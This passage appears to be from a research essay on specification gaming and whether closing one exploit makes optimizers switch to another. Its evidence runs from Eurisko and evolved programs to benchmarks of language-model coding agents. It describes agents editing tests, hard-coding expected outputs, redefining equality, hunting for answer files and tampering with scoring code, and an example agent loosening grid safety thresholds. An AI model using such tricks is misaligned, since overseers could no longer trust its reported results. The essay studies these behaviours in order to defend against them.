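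Eurisko kept finding loopholes, but its 1982 fleet as a whole was too different from its 1981 fleet to fit the word "nearest" well. The 1981 fleet included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs before the battle resumed. The directors banned repairs, which made the ship almost useless. For 1982 Eurisko designed a ship with massive weapons and practically no defence. Eurisko won again with a fleet that was mostly very fast and completely unarmoured, the reverse of the year before.

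One reason may be that the directors' new *Traveller* rules, besides forbidding things, changed what some moves did and made large guns much cheaper, which changed the value of many designs at once. The original argument assumes that a patch removes some plans and leaves the others as they were. A shield that only forbids actions can't create new options as these rules did, although engineers who redesign the system around it can.

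The tournament's runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one human player had found part of the same weakness. Most had not. Eurisko had few preconceptions from real life, but Lenat suggests that these players were applying real-life principles, which led them to the kind of fleet the rule-writers expected.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results each morning, discarding rules he considered bad and rewarding good ones. He credits himself with 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%, but attributes all the innovative designs to Eurisko. He was trying to win, so he had no reason to steer the program away from loopholes.

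The directors never found a set of rules that stopped Eurisko. Lenat said in an interview for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) that they had announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament. He did not compete in 1983. After the second win, the directors had asked him not to enter again and said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won that year.

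### Evolved creatures and programs

Digital evolution is an optimizer that copies candidate designs with random changes and usually keeps the highest-scoring ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers in this field. In five of them, the score failed to capture what the researchers wanted, and in three of those five, a second exploit appeared after the first was fixed.

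Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Many were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored each creature by how high its lowest block rose off the ground. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They scored nearly ten times better without jumping, by kicking the foot of the pole off the ground and toppling head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

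This is close to what the argument predicts. Being tall was an easy way to score before the fix, and the new measure still rewarded it.

William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between the atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists changed the model to prevent this, the search exploited another error in the model and found a very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

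The remaining case took three attempts to fix. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. Faster copying would have confused the results, so Ofria tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs.

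Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

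The first two versions of Ofria's filter evaluated an organism using a sample of its behaviour under test conditions. The third tracked the relevant quantity throughout the experiment. A runtime shield has the same advantage over a pre-deployment test, provided its specification refers to the right quantity.

Other fixes in the collection worked on the first attempt, as far as the stories show. In an experiment on learning, the researchers alternated food and poison, and neural networks evolved that ignored the items and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order solved the problem. In the video game *NERO*, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. After the developers fixed a bug in the game engine, the robots walked around the walls instead.

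The results for GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, are harder to classify. One evolved program passed a sorting test by always returning an empty list, which the test did not count as out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that new scores or bans on certain behaviours "eventually" led to real repairs in all these cases. The word suggests that some cases needed more than one patch.

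### Fixes in more recent systems

A sequel to that collection covers machine learning more broadly. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, present 26 stories, some of which are about useful discoveries. Eight of the 26 record a fix for an exploit, and only two of those eight have a later exploit in the same system:

| System | Exploit | Fix | Later exploit recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
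| Hide-and-seek agents | Ran away forever across an endless plain | Walls, and a penalty for leaving the area | Yes |
| *StarCraft II* agents | Let enemy shields recover so they could damage them again | A patch, with no details given | Yes, but the order is unclear |
| *StarCraft II* agents | Left the area where they had control, so the game's built-in AI fought for them | New boundary rules | No |
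| Robot claw | Moved between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding it | Visual cues that showed depth | No |
| *Pokémon Red* agent | Watched moving flowers and water to collect a reward for novelty | A higher threshold for novelty | No |
| Puzzle-writing language model | Added comments that misdescribed its puzzles to the model labelling them | Labels based on the code without the comments | No |
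| Search for harmful prompts | Found prompts that made the evaluator misjudge safe replies as unsafe | A judge that compared replies | No |
| Fusion reactor controller | Used magnetic coils in a way that strained the machine | Removal of those coils from its options | No |

The hide-and-seek agents played in two teams in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders would grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, out of the seekers' sight, until the researchers fixed this by enclosing the area. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in rooms, which was the kind of strategy the researchers wanted, and the seekers learned to climb over using ramps. Much later, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the outer wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes by exploiting an oddity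 in how the simulator applied forces.

Only the ramp trick is a possible substitution, because the fix had taken an exploit away only from the hiders. Even in that case, the hiders first responded with a legitimate strategy, so the fix initially seemed to have worked, as in Yudkowsky's happiness example.

The *StarCraft II* case is weaker evidence. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents began leaving their area of control after the researchers fixed the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, says the agents did this in early experiments that did not use the detailed reward for damage. The two exploits may have come from different rewards, in which case fixing the shield exploit did not cause the agents to leave their area.

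Of these cases, the fusion reactor most closely resembles the use of a shield. A controller trained by reinforcement learning had to keep hot plasma stable with magnetic coils. It succeeded, but it used some coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists feared it would break. They asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. The retrained controller controlled the plasma without the strain.

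A hard block worked here because the damage was a side effect and the controller had another way to do the task. The coils were also few and known, so the physicists did not have to define "too much strain" in general, which would have been much harder.

Several of the other successful fixes also removed what made the exploit possible. For example, comments could not mislead a model that was unable to read them. By contrast, Krcah's second score and the first patch to the carbon model excluded the behaviour the researchers had seen but left its cause in place. With so few cases, this pattern is only plausible, but it fits the condition that substitution requires the cause of the bad choice to survive the patch.

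### Why the counts do not give a rate

A quarter of the eight fixes led to a new exploit, but this is not a reliable estimate of the rate for patches in general. Both collections looked for surprising behaviour, and a patch that simply works is rarely surprising enough to report. Lehman and colleagues also selected their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

Suppose researchers apply 1,000 patches, of which 50 lead to another exploit and 950 work. If they report 40% of the failures and 2% of the successes, a collection of reported cases will contain 20 failures and 19 successes. About half the recorded patches will have failed, although the true failure rate is 5%.

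A collection might also miss failures. An account often ends with the fix because the researchers got the result they wanted and stopped looking. If a second exploit was subtler than the first, they may never have noticed it.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining a system against each newly found exploit cannot reliably prevent it from exploiting other weaknesses. Their cases are a reason for caution about relying on such patches, but can't establish how often patches fail or whether a particular one will.

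### A cleaning robot in a fully known world

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) used an artificial world small enough for a researcher to count every exploit. It had 25 cells, including four with dirt and one with a disposal bin. In each 40-step run, a simulated robot could move, vacuum up dirt one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A simple sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. The true reward, which the robot never received in training, was the number of units delivered to the bin.

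Osei first trained a robot on the sensor's score, with a small bonus for moving towards its next target. In its final run, the robot covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 for each unit it covered and for any unit it was still carrying at the end. This robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

It also picked up a third unit and never delivered it. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandonment, but the reported figures include a cost of 1 and no covers, which only an undelivered unit can explain.

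The timing of the penalties may have contributed to this. Covering dirt gains the robot one point and immediately loses it two, for a net loss of one. Picking up dirt also gains one point immediately, but the penalty for failing to deliver it comes only at the end of the run. The robot's training discounts future rewards by 5% per step, so a two-point penalty 14 steps away counts as 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98 points. Ignoring the small bonus for movement, a robot that picks up dirt at least 14 steps before the end therefore does slightly better than one that leaves it alone, even if it never delivers the dirt, though delivering it is better still.

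The penalty closed one exploit completely but the other only partly, so the second remained. Osei instead attributes the unfinished work to the robot moving back and forth near the edges of the grid. One final run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The second robot's training also differed in ways other than the penalty. It lasted 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of training data came from demonstrations of cleaning without exploits. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's true reward fell back towards the first robot's, so blocking the exploits was apparently not enough to teach it to clean.

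The most useful part of the paper is an exact equation for this world:

gain in sensor score = units delivered + cost

It follows from listing everything that can happen to a unit of dirt:

| What happens to the unit | Sensor score | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | +1 | 0 | +1 |
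| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor score equals the true reward plus the cost. For the second robot, the totals are 3 = 2 + 1. The cost therefore measures exactly how far the sensor overstates the robot's work. (The figures for the first robot don't quite agree. The sensor's score must start at 20, so the reported final score of 23 is a gain of 3, but Osei's check of the equation uses a gain of 2.)

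If engineers could guarantee that the cost never exceeded K, the number of units the robot delivered would always be at least the gain in sensor score minus K. A shield could enforce a limit of zero by removing the option to cover dirt and ensuring that a robot carrying dirt always had time to reach the bin. Every point gained would then be a real delivery, although a robot that did nothing would also satisfy the limit. Osei proposed a hard limit but tested only the penalty, on a single arrangement of dirt and bin.

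The equation holds because Osei wrote the whole world, including every way to raise the sensor's score. Osei warns that it depends on each unit having exactly one outcome and on the robot carrying only one at a time. A real robot might also push dirt under a sofa or block the sensor. If e is the gain from all the methods that nobody listed, the equation becomes:

gain in sensor score = units delivered + cost + e

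Limiting the cost does not limit e. To show that e is zero, engineers would have to certify that their list of exploits is complete. Krentsel and colleagues argue that this is generally impossible in an open world.

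## Experiments that close a shortcut to language-model agents

Researchers can test how closing a shortcut changes an agent's behavior by giving the same agent the same tasks with the shortcut open and then closed. Recorded cases lack this comparison, because they can't show what the agent would have done if nobody had patched the exploit. Since 2025 several groups have run roughly this experiment on language-model agents, in which a language model reads a task, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Most of these agents write software, where the usual shortcut is to pass the automatic tests without doing the work.

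To measure substitution, researchers have to count each kind of shortcut separately. Suppose an agent edits the tests in 40 of 100 runs, and in another 10 it writes code that recognizes the tests and returns whatever they expect. The researchers then lock the test files. Let B₀ be the number of runs that used the blocked shortcut before the lock, and let O₀ and O₁ be the numbers that used other shortcuts before and after it. The share of the blocked runs that moved to another shortcut is:

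s = (O₁ − O₀) / B₀

If the second trick still appears in 10 runs, s is 0 and there was no substitution. If it appears in 50, s is 1 and the lock did not reduce total cheating. If it appears in 18, s is 0.2, and total cheating has fallen from 50 runs to 18. Any fall in the total means that substitution was incomplete, but you can't calculate s from the total alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against pooling different kinds of exploit into one rate and recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole.

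### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description. One task is to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have equally many even and odd digits. For the range 10 to 20 and k = 3, the right answer is 2 (12 and 18). In the *one-off* version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as 3. In the *conflicting* version, one test requires the right answer and another requires a different answer for the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, so an agent whose program passes the tests must have taken a shortcut.

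The experiment used altered versions of 349 software tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and 103 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting software tasks, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but *CheatBench* (2026) tested more recent agents in ten kinds of work and found that cheating was still common.

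The exact percentages are uncertain because some tasks were faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out 66 of 348 conflicting software tasks because their altered test files are broken. Some don't even compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that each altered test rejected both the official solution and an unchanged program, but a broken file rejects everything, so it would pass that check. If the original experiment included the same faulty tasks, GPT-5's rate on the sound ones could be from 43% (if it passed every broken task) to 67% (if it passed none).

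Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds. Agents edited the tests, wrote special code for the tested cases, kept a count of calls so that the same input could produce different answers, or changed what counted as equal. GPT-5, for example, returned an object programmed to be equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the conflicting software tasks. The instructions forbade this but, unlike a shield, didn't make it impossible. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs, so at least 42% of those runs used a method other than editing the tests. This variety shows that agents had several ways to cheat, but it isn't evidence of substitution. The instructions also forbade shaping the code just to pass flawed tests, so all four methods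 broke the rules.

### Locking and hiding the tests

Zhong and colleagues then restricted the agents' access to the tests. In one condition they made the test files read-only and undid any edits before scoring. In another they hid the tests completely.

Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. Agents could still write special code for the tests or redefine equality, and some did. Total cheating by Opus 4.1 fell, so s was below 1, meaning that other tricks did not fully replace test editing. But the published comparison gives only total cheating for each level of access, so we can't tell whether those other tricks became more common.

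Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. Every cheating method except editing the tests depends on knowing what they expect, so hiding them removed information that the other methods all needed. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from programs that tried to handle unexpected requirements in general. However, agents with hidden tests also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, probably in part because tests specify behaviour that the written description leaves out. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the solvable tasks but left some shortcuts open.

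### A ban on something the models could not do

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating in one experiment. Zhong and colleagues tested four versions of the instructions on the conflicting puzzles, and every version banned modifying the tests. With little more than that ban, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest version also instructed the model to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if it found a flawed one, and not to shape its code to pass the tests. With this version, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

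The models in this experiment had no tools. They received the tests as text and could submit only the code of a function, so they couldn't have edited the tests even without the ban, and every cheat had to be inside the function. The high rates therefore don't reflect substitution, in which models turn to other tricks because they aren't allowed to edit the tests. The comparison does show that a rule against one shortcut gives little protection against others that serve the same purpose.

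The effect of stating a rule's purpose is less clear. The plainest statement of purpose, that a correct implementation matters more than passing flawed tests, appears in the second-strictest version but not in the strictest. The strictest version combines a wider ban with an order to stop and report, and either could account for most of the improvement over the narrow ban.

Instructions also mattered less on the software tasks, where agents had tools and could edit files. Replacing the strict instructions with looser ones raised GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 66%, and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, gives a similar example with later models. In one test, the agents had full internet access and were told that cheating was not allowed. A panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger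 models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, so these rates are rough.

For some models, adding a permitted alternative reduced cheating more than adding prohibitions. The strict instructions told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the standard setup required a fixed number of turns and returned the results of every failed attempt. Zhong and colleagues added a phrase that an agent could submit to end the run and hand the problem to a human. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on solvable tasks. Opus 4.1 changed much less. All the shortcuts were still open, so GPT-5 and o3 apparently tended to hand over the problem instead of cheating once they had a real way to do so.

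### Tasks that have an honest solution

When engineers close a shortcut, they normally hope the agent will pass by doing the work properly, which is impossible in ImpossibleBench. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks with honest solutions. The tasks fell into four families: processing data and training a model on it, tracing faults through server logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding datasets from fragments. The agents could run commands but had no internet access. The benchmark used a program outside their environment to recalculate the correct answers, and fixed rules to search records of each agent's actions for six categories of exploit.

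One task was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands to do honestly. In a run with o3, the agent found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two commands. Once Thaman removed the file, the intended method was the best plan left, and the same agent did the task honestly.

Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training used reinforcement learning, while V3's used mainly examples. This fits the idea that optimizing for reward encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

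Thaman then tried four ways of hardening the environment, separately and together:

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Agents see only the files they need | 4.1% |
| Randomized file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Scoring outside the environment, with strict checks and protected files | 3.8% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four, task success was 82.8%, compared with 83.2% without protection, a difference small enough to be chance. This is the best evidence here that blocking can work with almost no loss of task success. The stable success rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that blocked agents mostly did the work instead. An agent that invents its results usually fails when the scoring program recalculates them, so blocking that exploit wouldn't lower the success rate even if the agent then achieved nothing.

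### Did closing one category raise another?

Thaman's appendix gives only the total rate for each protection, so a larger fall in one category could hide a rise in another. Still, each protection lowered the total by itself, so agents did not replace every exploit they lost. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 5.7 points that the protections achieved together. We would expect this if several protections blocked the same exploits and agents seldom found new ones. If agents had substituted heavily, single protections would have achieved little until all four were in place.

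The figures for file access suggest the same conclusion. Taking answers from stray files or similar sources made up 24% of all exploits. If that share also holds for the unprotected runs, this category accounts for about 1.6 of the 6.5 points. Restricting file access lowered the total by 2.4 points, more than this category's estimated share. If some agents did switch to other kinds of exploit, the restriction must have prevented even more exploits outside this category, perhaps because agents could no longer read the code that checked their work.

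A more serious limit is that Thaman's rules recognize only known kinds of exploit, so an agent that switched to an unknown kind would count as honest. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but that result is compatible with a true rate of missed exploits of up to about 6%, which is as large as the whole benefit of hardening. The experiment therefore shows that agents rarely moved to another *recognized* shortcut.

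### When the honest route gets harder

Thaman also made the tasks harder, for example by adding data and decoys and tightening the time limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%, and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increases for the most honest models are too small to be reliable individually, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13.

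When an honest solution takes twice as many commands, any shortcut that the engineers failed to close becomes more attractive, even if the shortcut itself has not changed. Thaman reports the effect of hardening only as an average over all tasks, so the effect may be weaker on hard ones.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite: agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible. Thaman's harder tasks took more effort to solve honestly but no more effort to cheat on. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution could pass, and a harder task could make cheating harder too, because the agent had to understand more code before it could find a trick that worked.

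### Closing one route and watching another

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) came closest to measuring s. The agents had to improve machine-learning programs, and could inflate the reported score either by altering the scoring code or by using the held-back test data during training. The researchers closed each route separately, then both together, and counted attempts on each.

When the scoring code was open, agents tampered with it in half of their runs. When the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy instead, successful tampering fell to zero. They recorded no attempts to use the test data under any condition, so s was 0. A scripted attacker that always tried both routes succeeded whenever either was open, which confirms that the test-data route was available to the agents.

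But the language models were TinyLlama and an early Qwen chat model, both tiny by current standards, and they may have been too weak to find the second route. Each run also began in a fresh workspace, so the agents couldn't learn from earlier runs that tampering no longer helped. The tampering rate of exactly one half is also suspicious, because half of the runs used one agent design and half used another. Perhaps one design tampered every time and the other never did.

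More capable models do look for other routes. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine recent models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Copies of such projects often include later versions, where an agent can find the official fix. Gui removed the later versions and blocked internet access, but nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's records and then elsewhere on the machine. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded search was on a task where looking at installed software was a normal part of the job.

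In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash had to fix a fault in a video decoder. It tried to download the official code, confirmed that the connection had failed, and then looked for later versions in its own copy of the project. After these shortcuts failed, it worked out a fix from the code it had.

Gui did not run the same tasks with the answers left in place, so the experiment cannot show whether removing them made agents search more widely. Gui also chose tasks difficult enough to provoke cheating. Gui's explanation, that models learned to search for answers in training environments where answers were available, is plausible but untested. Earlier audits that Gui cites found that agents still looked for answers after their internet access was cut off, but did so less often when instructions named the forbidden sources.

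Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how well blocking would have worked in 456 recorded runs, 314 of which included cheating or attempted cheating. For each exploit, they worked out which of six isolation measures would have made it impossible. Scoring the work in a separate environment did best, and for four kinds of weakness it would have closed the recorded routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. None of the measures would have helped where the scoring program treated an error as a success or accepted work that missed the point of the task, because these are specification gaps that remain even when the agent is separated from the scoring program.

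These estimates assume that s is 0, because Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the measures in place. That assumption is doubtful for at least some agents, since in 80 of the 314 runs the agent used or attempted two or more independent exploits.

### Training against a growing list of patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of continued substitution, in experiments with simulated regulations instead of programming tasks. A language model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules and a scoring system and proposes plans. A second model simulates each plan's outcome and scores it. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a written patch to the rules, and later plans that violate a patch earn nothing. Training then makes the higher-scoring plans more likely, and the process repeats.

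The researchers ran five of these simulations for 100 rounds:

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

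The model found loopholes throughout training. In the drug-patent and credit-card simulations, later plans reused the mechanism of an earlier exploit and adapted to the wording of the patches. Liu, Mou and colleagues explain that many patches excluded the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. This closely matches Yudkowsky's prediction.

Patching still had an effect. The best scores mostly came early, so the loopholes found later generally scored lower. By the last round the pass rate was zero in four of the five simulations, which suggests that the accumulated patches were rejecting nearly everything the model proposed, possibly including legitimate plans.

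The drug-patent simulation also resembles real events. In the United States, makers of brand-name drugs could once delay a cheaper generic version with several successive 30-month stays, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that paying a generic rival to postpone its product could violate antitrust law. Companies also delay generics by moving patients to a slightly changed drug, and Congress has not passed bills that would restrict this. The model's loopholes appeared in roughly the same order. The three practices involve very different actions, but all delay competition. However, the model had probably read about them in its original training data, so the matching order is weak evidence about how it searches.

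In 32 simulations based on real regulations, the model with training rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had closed in reality. With the same kind of growing patch list but no training, it found 43%, which suggests that training helped it find loopholes. When the penalties in the scoring system were multiplied by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them.

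These results depend on language models to simulate the outcomes and judge the plans, and the researchers chose regulations they knew had loopholes. The results show that substitution can continue for a long time under favourable conditions, but not how common it is.

Two differences help explain why Thaman's protections held and these patches did not. Thaman removed files and protected the scoring program, which took away what many exploits needed, whereas the patches described the exploits one at a time. Thaman's agents were also not trained against the new protections, while the model in the simulations was trained against every patch. A shield removes options outright, as Thaman's protections did. But if the agent keeps learning behind the shield, it can keep searching for a way around it, which is how the model defeated the patches. None of these experiments trained an agent against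 a fixed block of that kind.

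## What growing capability does to a fixed shield

Engineers may keep the same shield for years while they replace the agent behind it several times. A newer agent can do more harm than an older one only through the specification gap or the model gap. How much more depends on whether the newer agent has more options, searches them better, or has a better model of the world than the shield has.

### Options, search and knowledge

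If the agent that controls the hot-water tank gets an account with an online shop, it could order a stronger pump and hire a plumber to install it. The pump would push water into the tank faster than the shield's model allows. A shield that checks only valve commands would let the order through, while one that permits only listed actions would block it, along with every harmless purchase. New options are most dangerous when the shield permits anything not explicitly forbidden. But even a short list of permitted actions can leave many options open if the agent can combine them. For example, a coding agent that is allowed to write files and run them can do almost anything a program on that machine can do.

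Better search makes the agent more likely to find the shield's existing misses, as in the earlier example of a thousand plans, but it doesn't add new ones. This effect ends once the agent has found the best permitted plan. For example, if a car is rewarded for speed and has a limit of 50, even a simple program can work out that it should drive at exactly 50, and a far more capable program would choose the same speed.

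An agent with a better model of the world can exploit a model gap without first discovering it by accident. The tank's agent flooded the floor while learning to use the high night-time pressure, which gave the engineers a chance to notice the problem. An agent that had read the water company's notices could plan for the pressure, and the engineers would have no earlier spills to learn from. Knowledge can also prevent accidents. If spilled water lowered the agent's reward, an agent that foresaw the pressure would keep the valve shut even when the shield allowed the agent to open it.

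### Limits that capability hardly affects

Some rules hold however clever the agent is, because they do not depend on anyone predicting what it will try. If a robot arm's motor cannot push with more than 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag), better planning will not make the motor stronger. An agent with a prepaid card and no other access to money cannot spend more than the balance.

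Physical limits protect people only from harm that the limited quantity controls. If a robot arm's motor is limited to 50 newtons, pushing a heavy tool with that force over one metre gives the tool 50 joules of energy. If the tool then hits a person and stops within a centimetre, the average force of the impact is 5,000 newtons. This breaks a rule that nobody may be hit with more than 50 newtons, even though the motor stayed within its limit. A more capable agent is more likely to discover that it can swing the tool, so the engineers would need to limit the arm's speed as well.

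### A theorem about fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent so capable that it finds the best plan for whatever objective it has. Their theorem is about *consequentialist* objectives, which score an outcome regardless of the actions that produced it.

In this model, a designer's true reward function, r*, gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* down exactly, so the agent receives an approximation, r̂, which the designer must choose before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected r̂.

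Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two imaginary agents. The first follows the best policy available without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot of this kind might act on the output of an untrained neural network, fall over and lie there. This agent's average true reward is V₀. The second agent knows its environment perfectly but maximizes an objective that contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot like this might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The second agent's average true reward is V̄, with standard deviation σ̄.

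A catastrophe is average performance below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. When V† equals V₀, a catastrophe means only that the designer would have been better off if the robot had done nothing.

**Theorem 1** states that if the agent's average performance reaches the threshold, r̂ must contain at least this many bits of information about r*:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be real. The largest of these averages is p. D measures how far the threshold is above the performance of an agent with an arbitrary objective:

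D = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)), where q = V̄ + σ̄/2

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what the environment makes possible.

The division by p is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs a contingency plan that covers about a million safe outcomes.

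In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and q is the proportion that are safe. Suppose that 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, that V† is 0.5, and that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then about 4 bits, so r̂ must contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If safe outcomes were 1,000 times rarer, the requirement would rise only to about 9 million bits. If instead each outcome were 1,000 times less likely to be attainable, it would rise to about 4 billion bits.

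Even 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, which is not much data for a modern AI developer. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by imagining a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of everything it will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. But D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome, which may be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full.

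The assumption of independent rewards is also very strong, since it means that learning how much people dislike a blackout in one city gives no information about how much they would dislike one in the next. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But the second theorem still treats the groups as independent, whereas language models generalize widely. The result is therefore better evidence for how a fixed objective could fail than for how likely it is to fail.

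Their example of such a failure is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could patch both tricks after identifying them, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that no single bad outcome is inevitable. Like Yudkowsky, they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

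Since the danger in this model comes from competence, limiting competence can help. Marklund and colleagues call this result *Goldilocks' Law*. They consider an agent that maximizes

λ × (expected r̂) − (distance from an uninformed policy)

where λ sets how hard it optimizes. As λ approaches zero, the agent behaves like the robot on the floor. As λ grows, it behaves more and more like an unrestricted maximizer. They prove that, for any limit on the number of bits, however small, there is an r̂ within that limit and a λ above zero that together give a better average result than V₀. The only condition is that uninformed policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. This shows that a good level of capability exists for a well-chosen r̂, but not how to find it or how much anyone would gain.

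### What follows for a filter on actions

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a shield, which filters actions instead of scoring outcomes, and no version of it could cover every such filter. A filter that permits only the best uninformed policy contains no information about what people want, yet the agent behind it achieves exactly V₀ however capable it becomes. Engineers can therefore always make a fixed shield safe in this sense if they are willing to make the agent useless.

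The theorem is more relevant to shields that leave the agent a lot of freedom. Suppose a specification rules out certain outcomes, as the tank's overflow rule does, and the agent can predict exactly what each plan will lead to. The engineers could get the same behaviour without a shield by scoring the forbidden outcomes below all the others. This would be another fixed consequentialist objective, so the minimum in Theorem 1 would apply to the combined information in the original objective and the specification. A page of temporal logic might add tens of thousands of bits, which would help little if the minimum is in the billions.

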